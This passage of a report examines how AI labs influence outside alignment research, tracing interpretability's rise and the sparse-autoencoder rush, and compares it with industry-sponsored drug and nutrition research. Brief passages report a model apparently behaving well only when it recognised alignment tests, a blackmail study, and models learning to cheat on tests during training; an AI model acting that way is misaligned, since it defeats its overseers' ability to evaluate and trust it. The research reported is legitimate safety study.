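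No comparable figures exist for research grants. The funder bulletin gives totals for each funder but doesn't separate recipients who want to slow the labs down from those who don't. The data may not improve when employees start selling shares in 2027, because the organisations that run donor-advised funds report which charities received money but not which donor recommended each grant. An outsider could see that an alignment nonprofit had received $5 million through such a fund without knowing whether the donor was an Anthropic engineer.

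## How interpretability research spread beyond the labs

The history of mechanistic interpretability helps show how mentoring, model access, job prospects and money combine. The field, which explains a model's behaviour through its internal computations, got its name at OpenAI in 2020. By 2025 hundreds of people worked on it, many of them outside the labs.

The labs have little reason to fear interpretability research, and Anthropic regards it as commercially valuable. Its history can therefore show how lab staff influence what outsiders study, but not whether outsiders avoid questions that could hurt a lab.

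### From circuits to sparse autoencoders

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the term "mechanistic interpretability" to Chris Olah, who introduced it in Circuits, a series of online articles by OpenAI researchers about image-recognition models. Olah wanted to distinguish his group's work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a model's decision and which many researchers had begun to distrust. His group studied which neurons detect a curve, for example, and how the connections between them make that possible. They called such a set of connected neurons a circuit.

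Olah and several colleagues moved to Anthropic and began studying language models in 2021. One early discovery there was the induction head, a component that helps a model continue patterns. Given the text "ABABA", it locates the B that followed an earlier A and makes the model more likely to write B next.

Most neurons are harder to explain because they respond to several unrelated things. If an auditor finds that a neuron for "female" excites a neuron for "nurse" and inhibits one for "doctor", that looks like bias. But if a neuron for wheels, women and trees excites one for cars, nurses and waterfalls, the auditor can't tell what the connection means. Neurons likely respond to unrelated things because models use more concepts than they have neurons, and so store each concept as a pattern across many neurons.

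A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate these patterns. It takes the model's activations at some point, a list of numbers *x*, and converts them into a much longer list *h* in which nearly every entry is zero. It then rebuilds the activations as

*x̂* = *b* + *h*₁*d*₁ + *h*₂*d*₂ + …

where *b* is a constant and each *d* is a pattern that should correspond to one concept. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

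‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(|*h*₁| + |*h*₂| + …).

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises the network for using many concepts at once. A larger *λ* leaves fewer entries active, which makes the result easier to read but a worse match for the original model. The penalty is the same for one entry of 4 as for two entries of 2, so the method may split a single concept in two for no good reason.

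Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* showed in October 2023 that the method could extract readable concepts from a very small language model. Hoagy Cunningham and other researchers outside the frontier labs had posted similar results a few weeks earlier. In May 2024 Anthropic did the same with a version of Claude, and amplified its concept of the Golden Gate Bridge until the chatbot mentioned the bridge in all its answers.

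### A grant call and a course

Researchers outside the labs could get funding for interpretability work well before sparse autoencoders became popular. *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (Bergal, 2021) lists interpretability as one of four research directions for which it sought proposals. Olah, by then at Anthropic, wrote the interpretability section.

A lab researcher wrote the description of the interpretability work that Open Philanthropy, a major funder, wanted from outsiders, and he modeled it on his own research, Circuits. He asked for work that would help turn trained networks into algorithms people can understand. He wrote that Open Philanthropy was open to other ideas, but that successful projects would most likely resemble Circuits. He suggested studying new circuits, dealing with neurons that respond to unrelated things, and finding ways to scale the approach to larger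 models. The largest circuit anyone had reverse engineered by then had only about 50,000 parameters.

Many of the newcomers had no background in language research, or even in machine learning. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, they often came because they feared AI could cause human extinction and thought understanding models would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023, they shared most of their results on forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. MATS was one of their main ways into the field.

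Neel Nanda did a great deal to teach interpretability outside the labs. Longterm Wiki's *About Neel Nanda* says he worked under Chris Olah at Anthropic before leading Google DeepMind's interpretability team. It also credits him with educational materials and TransformerLens, a software library for examining language models. He gave 30 people a month of remote training for MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort. Their reading groups covered four papers, three of them from Anthropic. The newest, *Towards Monosemanticity*, had come out less than two months before the course began.

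Ten of the 30 went on to the main programme. Another 14 people took the course knowing they couldn't progress, which suggests that many wanted to learn the subject even without the prospect of a fellowship.

At that cohort's two-day symposium, 52 per cent of the talks featured interpretability, and 37 per cent featured mechanistic interpretability in particular. The interpretability talks filled the whole first day. Nanda's fellows made up only 16 per cent of the cohort, so if every fellow gave about the same number of talks, more than half of those on mechanistic interpretability came from other streams. Some of the other mentors worked outside the labs, such as Lee Sharkey of Apollo Research, who had co-written the paper with Cunningham.

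Anthropic's staff also played a small part in funding the cohort. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* thanks Open Philanthropy and several other donors, especially Tristan Hume, a co-author of Anthropic's 2022 interpretability papers, and says the programme could not have run without them. There is no sign that Hume or the others asked for more interpretability research.

MATS thought mechanistic interpretability had become too dominant and planned to reduce its share of the next cohort in favour of evaluations, oversight and control, though it noted that would-be fellows and mentors remained keen on the subject. The following summer, one project listed by MATS still involved reverse engineering networks with a single hidden layer. As long as Nanda's stream had so many of the places, MATS had limited room to move away from a trend that had come partly from the labs.

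### What drew academics in

University researchers had been studying the insides of language models since at least 2016. They had their own workshop by 2018, and a major language conference had a track on the subject by 2020. They were already looking for neurons that tracked grammar or sentiment, and training simple classifiers on a model's activations to find out what information the activations contained.

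Saphra and Wiegreffe describe their frustration when newcomers repeated some of this work. One example is activation patching, in which a researcher replaces some of a model's activations with those from another prompt to see what changes. Academics had used it on language models in 2020, but Nanda's popular guide credited a 2022 paper. Beginners' reading lists often started with papers from 2021 or 2022, around the time of Anthropic's first papers. Good teaching materials helped the subject spread, but they also spread the idea that a lab's work came first.

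Many academics nevertheless adopted the new name. Saphra and Wiegreffe give three reasons, with some irony: doctoral applicants were especially excited about mechanistic interpretability, charities linked to effective altruism had given millions of dollars for it, and student societies discussed it over free meals.

These incentives can work without anyone at a lab speaking to a professor. A student reads Anthropic's papers and asks to work on something similar, and the professor has a reason to agree. But a professor who starts calling old research "mechanistic" hasn't changed topic, so counting papers that use the word would exaggerate how far the labs changed academic research. Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the older community and may be quicker to notice what newcomers borrowed than what they added, though they credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular.

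### The rush to sparse autoencoders

In April 2024 Olah, Carter and colleagues (2024) estimated that mechanistic interpretability had perhaps 50 full-time positions worldwide. Anthropic had 17 of them, having hired ten people during 2023, so anyone hoping for a career in the field had good reason to follow its work. The podcaster Robert Wiblin said in his introduction to a 2025 interview with Nanda that the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. His figure probably includes students and part-time researchers, so it can't be combined with the 2024 estimate to calculate a growth rate.

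Outsiders took up sparse autoencoders within months of *Towards Monosemanticity*. Saphra and Wiegreffe list eleven follow-ups to the paper, all from 2024. Five came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and the other six had lead authors outside those companies. The list isn't exhaustive, but it shows that competing labs and outsiders began this work at about the same time. In an April 2024 update whose format imitated Anthropic's updates, Nanda's team at DeepMind said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to study them in more depth.

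In August 2024, Chris Potts, who studies language at Stanford, wrote publicly that the convergence on sparse autoencoders seemed premature, because the method had no record of practical success to justify neglecting the alternatives. In *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), his notes to a comic rap song about the dispute, he recalls that from May 2024 to March 2025 people would say "mech-interp" and mean only sparse autoencoders. Junior researchers sometimes told him they knew of no other approach.

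Potts has a stake in this because his group works on a competing family of methods. But he made his complaint when enthusiasm was at its peak, so it wasn't hindsight.

### Google DeepMind changes direction

DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders by the usual measures, such as how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations. It then tried them on a practical task, and Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in March 2025.

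The team compared how well sparse autoencoders and a linear probe could detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised with tricks that the detector hadn't seen in training. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and flags the request if the total is high enough. The team trained the detectors on about 4,000 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources.

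The probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar tricks. A detector that used a single concept from a sparse autoencoder couldn't fit its training data. With about 20 concepts it could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar tricks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Sparse autoencoders did help the team notice a flaw in its data, where formatting details gave away which requests were harmless. They seemed better at suggesting what to look for than at detecting something researchers had already defined. Smith and colleagues lowered the method's priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in it.

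Other results were similar. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) matched several apparent successes of sparse autoencoders with simpler techniques. Their results became substantially more negative as the work went on, as they explain in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. Nanda was a co-author, so the work wasn't fully independent of DeepMind. On a benchmark from Potts's group at Stanford, simple methods were also better than sparse autoencoders at steering a model's behaviour.

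Potts says most negative evaluations had little influence until prominent insiders turned against the method, when attitudes changed abruptly. If he is right, outsiders responded to who was speaking as well as to the evidence. But the insiders had read the outsiders' work. Smith and colleagues say their own results weren't enough to justify a change of direction, and cite the Stanford benchmark among the other findings that persuaded them.

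In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up trying to reverse engineer whole networks. It now preferred to work on specific safety problems, starting with the simplest method that might succeed, and invited other researchers, including academics, to do the same.

Its main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misbehaviour in some alignment tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Researchers took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt about being tested and a prompt about normal use, then subtracted that difference from its activations while it ran. The model then misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple subtraction. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said he had learned little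 from the first half of 2024, when his team was trying to improve the scores of sparse autoencoders without asking what they were good for.

The DeepMind team denied that it had changed course to prove its worth to Google and said it had a lot of autonomy. It also pointed out that outsiders, including Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research and the academics Stephen Casper and Jacob Steinhardt, had made similar arguments earlier. DeepMind's new programme was thus partly an outside idea, though the idea probably reached more people under a lab's name.

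### Who followed

Nobody seems to have counted interpretability projects before and after DeepMind's announcement. Fellows with mentors at labs are the most likely to have changed their research early. DeepMind illustrated its approach with four MATS projects, three supervised by its own staff and one by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic. In one of them, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang found a way to stop a model learning an unwanted lesson from its training data without changing the data. These fellows had started before the announcement, so they could learn of their mentors' changing interests well before other outsiders read about them.

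The rest of the field was slower to change. In December 2025, DeepMind's team thought most interpretability researchers still preferred basic science driven by curiosity. A commenter defended that preference, arguing that researchers who must explain in advance how their work will help are less likely to make important discoveries. The team's members disagreed among themselves about how much basic science to do.

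Arb Research listed reverse engineering, sparse coding and pragmatic interpretability as separate agendas that same month. Of the eleven people it named under reverse engineering, only Olah and OpenAI's Leo Gao also appeared in its lists of lab staff. The eleven also included Yonatan Belinkov, an academic who had complained in 2023 that newcomers ignored earlier research. Mostly outsiders worked on the most ambitious version of interpretability, which Wiblin says Nanda now considers "probably dead". They had taken up an agenda that lab staff made popular, and they kept working on it after one lab stopped.

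The pragmatic approach became more common in 2026. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* complains about this trend and argues that constant comparison with simpler methods will eliminate work aimed at understanding. Model forensics, which DeepMind's interpretability researchers helped outsiders take up, also fits this approach.

Interest in sparse autoencoders also continued. Anthropic moved on to related methods in 2025, and some of its fellows released open-source tools for tracing circuits. In 2026 researchers defended sparse autoencoders against the Stanford benchmark in a new paper, which prompted Potts's song.

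### Did Anthropic's leaders and their funders cause the surge?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, is the best-known critic of the field's enthusiasm for interpretability. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, in the magazine AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) wrote that attention to interpretability should depend on its track record and not be "primarily a function of the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". The publication Transformer later quoted this as an explanation for the surge of interest.

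The article offers no evidence for that clause. Most of it concerns the track record, including saliency maps that hardly changed when researchers scrambled parts of the model and a months-long DeepMind study that only partly explained one behaviour. It recommends studying patterns across many neurons instead, an approach Hendrycks helped develop.

The claim about grantmakers has some support. Grants made interpretability easier to enter, though they did not oblige anyone to choose it. Olah's section of the 2021 call came before most of the growth, and MATS acknowledged in 2023 that its funders' preferences had some effect on its choice of mentors. But the same call also covered three other kinds of research, and MATS decided to cut mechanistic interpretability's share while Open Philanthropy was among its main donors.

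The case that Anthropic's leaders drove this spread is weaker. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, published a prominent essay urging more work on interpretability in April 2025, after the rush to sparse autoencoders and a month after DeepMind moved away from them. His enthusiasm may have helped Anthropic's interpretability team grow before then. But outsiders mostly encountered the company's researchers, through their papers, Olah's text for the funder, and the reading list of a former colleague who now worked for a competitor.

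Interpretability may also have spread for reasons unrelated to Anthropic's leaders. Experiments on small open-weight models are cheap, early results such as induction heads gave researchers reason to think the work could succeed, and many people find it fascinating to look inside a network. Hendrycks and Hiscott also suggest that it attracts researchers with a taste for neat, complete explanations. That fits poorly with their claim about leaders and grantmakers, since people with that taste would have been interested anyway.

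Lab staff were also behind some of these other causes, including Nanda's teaching and Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders that DeepMind trained for its open-weight models and gave away. Potts estimates that the computing needed to train it would cost between $210,000 and $350,000, more than most independent researchers could spend. Outsiders could experiment cheaply with large sparse autoencoders partly because a lab had already paid to train them.

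In 2017 academics used a sparse autoencoder to find readable concepts in the lists of numbers that represent words, but no surge of similar work followed. The comparison with later years is rough, because language models were far more important by 2023, and more people would probably have wanted to study their internals whatever Anthropic did. The work by Cunningham's team suggests that outsiders would have tried sparse autoencoders too. It is much harder to explain without Anthropic why so many people chose that method in 2024, when there was little evidence that it was more useful than the alternatives. Hendrycks's claim is therefore more convincing as an explanation of the method's popularity that year than of the whole field's growth, and even then the influence came mainly from Anthropic's researchers.

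## Sponsored research in pharmacology and nutrition

Drug and food companies have funded outside scientists for decades, often to study the companies' own products, and other researchers have measured the effects. Their work provides evidence, missing from the history of interpretability, about what happens to questions that could cost a sponsor money.

A sponsor can influence the questions scientists ask, the design of their studies, and the conclusions they reach. The worry about alignment research is mostly about questions, but most of the evidence from medicine concerns results and conclusions, which are easier to count.

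### Questions that suit the sponsor

Alice Fabbri and her colleagues at the University of Sydney looked for studies in any field of how industry sponsors influence research agendas. They searched three databases up to September 2017 and excluded work that dealt only with methods, results or conclusions. They found 36 articles, according to the university's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018).

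Nineteen of the articles compared research topics by sponsor. Industry tended to favour research on products, processes or activities that companies could sell. Food companies, for example, preferred research on single nutrients, which they can add to a product and advertise, over research on whole diets. Seven articles drew on internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries, and described how companies tried to reshape entire fields, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The remaining ten, which used surveys and interviews, found that scientists with industry funding tended to move towards applied work with commercial uses. Scientists disagreed about how much say industry should have over research agendas, and their views tended to depend on whether they took its money.

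Different sponsors would be expected to pay for different topics, and the nineteen comparisons are cross-sectional, so they can't show whether anyone changed topic for the money. Interviews come closer to showing this, but *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* warns that researchers may overlook outside influences on their own agendas. It also cites work that found no significant skew in academic agendas from the commercialisation of research.

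Industry and other sponsors can test largely different drugs. *The Effects of Industry Sponsorship on Comparator Selection in Trial Registrations* examined drug trials for six conditions in children, including autism, depression and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Of the 84 drugs, 61 (73 per cent) had trials sponsored only by industry or only by others. For four of the six conditions, the divide between the two groups was greater than in 97 per cent of random arrangements of the data. When the two groups don't test the same drugs, nobody can check one group's results against the other's.

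In *Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda*, Fabbri, Chartres and colleagues (2017) also sorted 213 randomised trials from nutrition and obesity research by topic and funder. Two-thirds of the trials with food-industry money changed people's intake of specific nutrients. Across all funders, 44.2 per cent of trials changed nutrients as part of a lower-calorie diet, 11.3 per cent changed particular foods, and two trials (0.9 per cent) changed whole dietary patterns, so public and charitable funders had neglected whole diets too.

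The study reports that 33.1 per cent of industry-funded trials and 66.9 per cent of the others examined dietary behaviour, such as eating away from home (*p* = 0.002). The two percentages add up to exactly 100, which would be a coincidence if they described separate groups of trials. They may instead be the shares of dietary behaviour trials funded by industry and by others, in which case interpreting them would require knowing how many trials each funded overall.

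A companion paper, *Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda* (Fabbri, Chartres and Bero, 2017), examined 121 cohort studies, which follow people over time without changing what they eat, and found no significant difference in topics by funder. Half the studies looked at single foods or food groups, 18.2 per cent at dietary patterns and 17.4 per cent at specific nutrients. But only 8.3 per cent, or about ten studies, disclosed food-industry funding. If 27 per cent of all such studies cover dietary behaviour, ten picked at random would include none on that subject about 4 per cent of the time, so even a complete absence of the subject from the industry-funded studies would have been only borderline evidence of a difference.

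Because so few papers disclosed industry money, the researchers next looked at the projects that companies listed themselves. *How food companies shape the nutrition research agenda* (Cambridge University Press) considered ten large food and drink companies, but only Coca-Cola and Mars, through its cocoa research centre, listed their projects in enough detail. Those projects had produced 204 publications, of which 40.7 per cent focused on physical activity and 22.1 per cent on specific nutrients. About a tenth dealt with research methods or integrity, which a company might fund to cast doubt on other people's studies. These figures describe two unusually open companies, and without a comparison group they can't show how much of the exercise research would have happened anyway.

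### Sound methods and convenient comparisons

Sponsored drug trials are often as well run as others. The main evidence is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues that combined 75 papers comparing sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. It was published by Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. The reviewers found no difference in how well studies randomised patients, concealed who would get which treatment, kept track of participants or avoided selective reporting of outcomes. Sponsored studies were better at blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing which treatment a patient is getting. In the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), review co-author Lisa Bero attributes the similarity largely to regulation.

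A trial can pass all these checks and still favour the sponsor, because the sponsor chose what to compare its drug with. The sponsor can test a rival drug at a dose low enough to make it look ineffective or high enough to cause more side effects. It can also avoid rivals altogether. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company, or a different dose.

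In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres, Davis and colleagues reviewed company-funded trials that compared newer antipsychotics with each other. The sponsor's drug came out ahead in nine out of ten of these trials, according to *Effectiveness of second generation antipsychotics*. The three results in the title can't all be right if they measure the same thing. Heres and colleagues looked for explanations in the doses, the choice of patients, the statistics and the wording of the reports, none of which would require anyone to falsify data.

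Merck's trial comparing its painkiller Vioxx with an older drug, naproxen, shows how a comparison can also serve marketing. Merck said the trial was meant to show that Vioxx caused fewer stomach problems. The company's chief scientist described it as one of several "small marketing studies which are intellectually redundant".

### What sponsored studies find and conclude

Lundh and colleagues expressed the effect of sponsorship as risk ratios. A ratio of 1.27 for favourable results means that if 60 of every 100 independent studies favoured a drug, about 76 of every 100 sponsored studies would.

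| Outcome, sponsored compared with other studies | Risk ratio | 95 per cent confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on efficacy | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

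The reviewers rated the evidence on efficacy as moderate in quality, the evidence on conclusions as low and the evidence on harms as very low. The interval for harms is so wide that sponsorship could make favourable findings more or less common. The ratio of 0.83 suggests that authors of sponsored studies more often drew conclusions their own results did not support. (The National Academies' account of Bero's talk says sponsored studies were "about 30 times more likely" to report significant efficacy, evidently a slip for about 1.3 times.)

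These ratios have an innocent explanation, at least in part. A company that drops its weak drugs early runs its expensive late trials on drugs that work. *Phacking in Clinical Trials and How Incentives Shape the Distribution of Results* finds that this selection explains nearly all of the excess significant results in large companies' final-stage trials, but not in those of small companies.

In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024), the economist Tamar Oostrom compared trials that tested the same antidepressants or antipsychotics against each other under different sponsors. Wyeth's drug Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in twelve of the fourteen trials that only Wyeth funded. With other funding, Effexor did better in one trial out of three.

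On average, the same drug appeared 49 per cent more effective when its maker sponsored the trial, with its advantage over the other treatments rising by 0.17 standard deviations from a base of 0.35. It was also 73 per cent more likely to be the most effective drug in the trial. Oostrom found that companies also pick weak rivals, but these figures exclude that effect because she compared trials with the same rivals.

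Trials of the same pair of drugs had similar doses, lengths and patients regardless of who paid for them, so differences in design explained little of the effect. Most of it arose because companies tended not to publish trials in which their own drug had done badly. A reader can't detect this by checking a published trial for flaws, so sponsored trials can look as sound as others and still give a misleading picture together. The effect was smaller after 2005, when leading journals began requiring trials to be registered in advance. Oostrom studied only psychiatric drugs, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere in medicine.

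Estimates for nutrition vary more. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes a study by Lesser and colleagues of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable result were four to eight times higher when the drink's manufacturer had paid for the research. If half of the independent papers were favourable, 80 to 89 per cent of the sponsored ones would be. None of the 16 experiments funded only by industry found an unfavourable effect, compared with seven of the other 19.

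*A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* later found only 3.2 per cent more positive findings in industry-funded studies. Some nutrition scientists think critics exaggerate the problem. A position paper from the Academy of Nutrition Sciences, *Nature of the evidence base and approaches to guide nutrition interventions*, argues that bias is not necessarily greater in food-industry studies and that most university contracts let researchers publish whatever they find. It accepts that sponsorship has biased conclusions about artificially sweetened drinks and weight.

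### Control of compounds and data

An outside scientist can't test an unapproved drug unless its manufacturer supplies it, and the manufacturer can attach conditions. *Sponsors’ participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* reports that sponsors often own the trial data and that academic authors often face limits on what they may publish. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 600 trials and reports that in about a fifth of them, only company analysts analysed the data.

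Bero and her colleagues used internal documents to study how one company exercised this control over research on gabapentin, a drug it had tested for nerve pain. The company intended to publish results only if they showed a statistically significant benefit. Seven of its 19 trials were never published. Some of the published trials replaced the outcome the researchers had originally planned to report with a different one. Without the documents, which most companies never have to release, outsiders could not easily have known that the replacement outcomes were chosen later.

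### Sugar, heart disease and tooth decay

The sugar industry's funding of heart research is probably the most famous case in nutrition. In 1965 the Sugar Research Foundation, a trade body, paid Harvard scientists to review the evidence on diet and heart disease. Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz (2016), in *Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research*, reconstructed the arrangement from the foundation's documents. The foundation set the review's objective, supplied articles for it and received drafts. The review blamed fat and cholesterol for heart disease and played down the evidence against sugar. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published it in 1967 with no mention of the foundation's funding.

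The historians David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer dispute the story, often told by journalists, that the sugar industry paid Harvard scientists and so turned diet policy against fat. CUNY SPH's *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018) describes their argument. The Harvard team, led by Mark Hegsted, had just finished a study funded by the dairy industry. It found that saturated fat raised cholesterol and sugar had little effect, which dismayed the sponsor. The sugar foundation heard about the findings and paid the scientists to develop their theory in a review. Food companies were funding supporters of both the fat and sugar theories, and scientists did not yet have to disclose such money.

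Kearns, Schmidt and Apollonio (2018), in *The sugar industry's influence on policy*, replied that Hegsted's record with the dairy industry was irrelevant because the review had applied a double standard to the evidence on sugar. They also denied having concluded that the review changed the course of policy. Johns and Oppenheimer answered that members of Kearns's group had told journalists the review helped "derail the discussion about sugar for decades". They added that the American Heart Association had advised the public to limit saturated fat before the review, and that they saw no evidence the review would have been different without the foundation's money.

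*The reality behind the 'Big Sugar' conspiracy theory*, an opinion column in the Washington Examiner, points out that Hegsted later helped draft national dietary goals that urged a 40 per cent cut in sugar. This makes it hard to argue that the foundation changed his mind. The Harvard team already agreed with the foundation, so the case looks more like the industrial selection that Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe.

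The foundation's treatment of an unwelcome result is harder to defend. It funded rodent experiments that suggested sugar might raise blood fats through gut bacteria and might be linked to bladder cancer. *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies* (Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz, 2017) reports that the foundation withheld this information in 1970 and also ended the funding.

In 1966 the US National Institute of Dental Research began planning a programme to eradicate tooth decay within a decade. The sugar industry had known for years that sugar damaged teeth, but as early as 1950 its research foundation's stated aim in dental research was to control decay without restricting carbohydrates. The foundation later helped pay for work on an enzyme to break up plaque and a vaccine against decay.

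*Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* (Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt, 2015) reports that the foundation's successor convened its own panel on research priorities in October 1969, and that eight of the nine members of the dental institute's steering committee took part. The industry then sent the institute a report. Kearns and colleagues compared the documents line by line and found that 78 per cent of the industry's report was copied or paraphrased in the institute's first call for research applications in 1971. The programme's priorities left out ways of getting people to eat less sugar.

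The 78 per cent is the share of the industry's text that reached the call; it doesn't measure how much of the call came from industry. The institute's scientists had already experimented with similar enzymes and vaccines, so they may have liked the industry's suggestions on scientific grounds. Kearns and colleagues relied on one collection of industry papers and couldn't interview the main participants. Even so, this is strong evidence that a public funder can adopt a company's preferred questions, which scientists who have never taken industry money will then compete to answer.

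### Coca-Cola and research on exercise

In 2015 journalists revealed that Coca-Cola had funded the Global Energy Balance Network, a group led by four American university scientists. The group mainly argued that no compelling evidence linked sugary drinks to obesity. Neither the company nor the universities had disclosed the funding agreement on their websites, and the universities released it only in response to freedom of information requests.

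Serôdio, McKee and Stuckler (2018) then searched the funding statements of scientific papers and found 389 articles from 2008 to 2016 that acknowledged money from Coca-Cola or from national branches that had published lists of recipients. They found that the abstracts emphasized physical activity and "energy balance", the idea that weight depends on the difference between calories eaten and calories burned.

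Coca-Cola's disclosure lists named 218 researchers. Only 42 of them were among the 907 authors of papers that met the company's own criteria. This comparison exaggerates the gap because most co-authors never receive the grant themselves, but 152 papers had no author on the lists.

Coca-Cola also had some influence over what scientists discussed. It donated $100,000 to an international congress on physical activity in 2012. *Big food and drink sponsorship of conferences and speakers* quotes one of its executives, who wrote that the sponsorship had "allowed us two panels". She added that the company had suggested a topic but had no other part in designing them. *How Coca-Cola Shaped the International Congress on Physical Activity and Public Health* (Wood, Ruskin and Sacks, 2020) describes emails in which the company and its sponsored researchers discussed which topics to present. Coca-Cola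 also used the congress to build relationships with public health leaders whose authority could make its message more credible.

Drug companies cultivate influential physicians because doctors trust a respected colleague more than a sales representative. *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes* covers 195 drug trials from 2013. In two-thirds of them, at least one lead investigator had personal financial ties to the industry. Of the 397 lead investigators, 39 per cent had been paid as advisers or consultants and 20 per cent as speakers. Companies may hire people who already know the most about a drug, so the payments alone don't show that anyone's judgement changed.

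Defenders of Coca-Cola's grants could similarly argue that exercise is good for people and that the scientists who study it may never have wanted to study sugar. Bero calls such work "distracting research" because it draws attention away from the harm a product does, and her term applies even if every paper is accurate. The stronger criticism is that the network used its work on exercise to support a claim about sugary drinks, so the dispute became one about its conclusions rather than just its choice of topic.

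### Research that public funders did not pay for

Drug companies have paid for much research that nobody else was likely to fund. A late-stage trial costs $35 million on average, and Oostrom cites an estimate that industry funds 70 per cent of trials. Among the 600 most-cited trials of 2019 to 2022, industry alone paid for 303 and public funders alone for 104. Without Wyeth's trials, only three comparisons of Effexor and Prozac would remain.

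These trials are useful even when their results favor the sponsor's product. Doctors can learn something from most of them about whether a drug works, and a reader who knows roughly how large the sponsorship effect is can adjust for it. That adjustment doesn't help with questions no sponsor wanted to study, such as how an expensive new drug compares with a cheap old one.

The case for sponsorship is weaker in nutrition, where food companies were involved in only 13.4 per cent of articles in highly cited journals in 2018. But public funders did not fill the gap there either, as the two obesity trials of whole dietary patterns show. Removing an industry's money doesn't automatically lead to the research that the industry neglected.

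### How far the comparison with alignment research holds

Each of these mechanisms has a rough counterpart in alignment research.

| In medicine and nutrition | Nearest counterpart in alignment research | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for topics that suit the product | Mentors' project pitches and the labs' lists of research problems | Philanthropists, not labs, have supplied most of the outside money |
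| Choosing a weak rival for a drug | Choosing which simpler methods a new technique has to beat | Google DeepMind's own staff ran a comparison that hurt their favoured method |
| Controlling unapproved compounds | Controlling deeper model access | Anyone can question a public chatbot or download an open-weight model |
| Owning and withholding trial data | Redactions and review of joint papers | Outsiders who use public interfaces own their results |
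| Cultivating influential physicians | Mentoring, job offers and friendships | Influence also runs the other way, as with AI control, which reached the labs from Redwood |
| Supplying text for a public funder's call | Olah's section of Open Philanthropy's 2021 call | Readers of that call could see who had written it |

The biggest difference is that alignment research has no standard outcome measure. Psychiatrists score antidepressants on accepted scales, so Lundh and colleagues could count favourable results and Oostrom could compare them across sponsors. Alignment researchers often invent a new test for each paper. The field has no equivalent of seventeen trials of the same two drugs under different funders, and without such repetition nobody can calculate a sponsorship effect.

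A favourable result is also less clearly defined in alignment research than in drug trials. A drug trial usually tests one product that the sponsor wants to sell, but an alignment study may concern a training method, a small open model or systems that don't exist yet. A reviewer could argue that the blackmail study by Anthropic's fellows is favourable to the company or that it is unfavourable.

The postdoc's comparison of chatbots most resembles a drug trial, because it tests named products against each other and a company could clearly win or lose. Most alignment research is more like nutrition research, where a sponsor's product is only one of many things scientists could study, and the sponsor can benefit just by keeping them studying the others.

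The medical evidence is least useful for understanding fellowships, since most of it concerns company-run trials and grants to established scientists. *The ‘snowball effect’*, a study of people who took alcohol-industry money early in their careers, notes that little research has examined how scientists decide whether to seek such funding or what it is like to have it.

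## What outside researchers gain from lab staff

The case for close contact with companies in alignment research depends more on knowledge than on money, because lab employees know unpublished things about frontier models. In medicine, the benefits of such contact have included money, since drug companies have paid for trials that nobody else would run.

### The argument for knowledge transfer

People who train frontier models see them go wrong during training. A model may learn to cheat on a test or pick up an odd habit from its data, and the company may fix the problem before release. Outside researchers never see these failures, so they have to guess which ones matter and can spend a year on a problem that doesn't occur in real training runs.

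Lab staff also know which methods their colleagues have tried and dropped. Researchers seldom write up failures, and companies have little reason to make them do so, though Google DeepMind did publish its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. Suppose a fellow has 17 weeks and five plausible methods, only one of which works, and each takes three weeks to test. If she tests them in random order, she will need nine weeks on average to find the one that works. If her mentor can rule out two of the failures on the first day, the average falls to six weeks, leaving 11 weeks for the rest of the project instead of eight.

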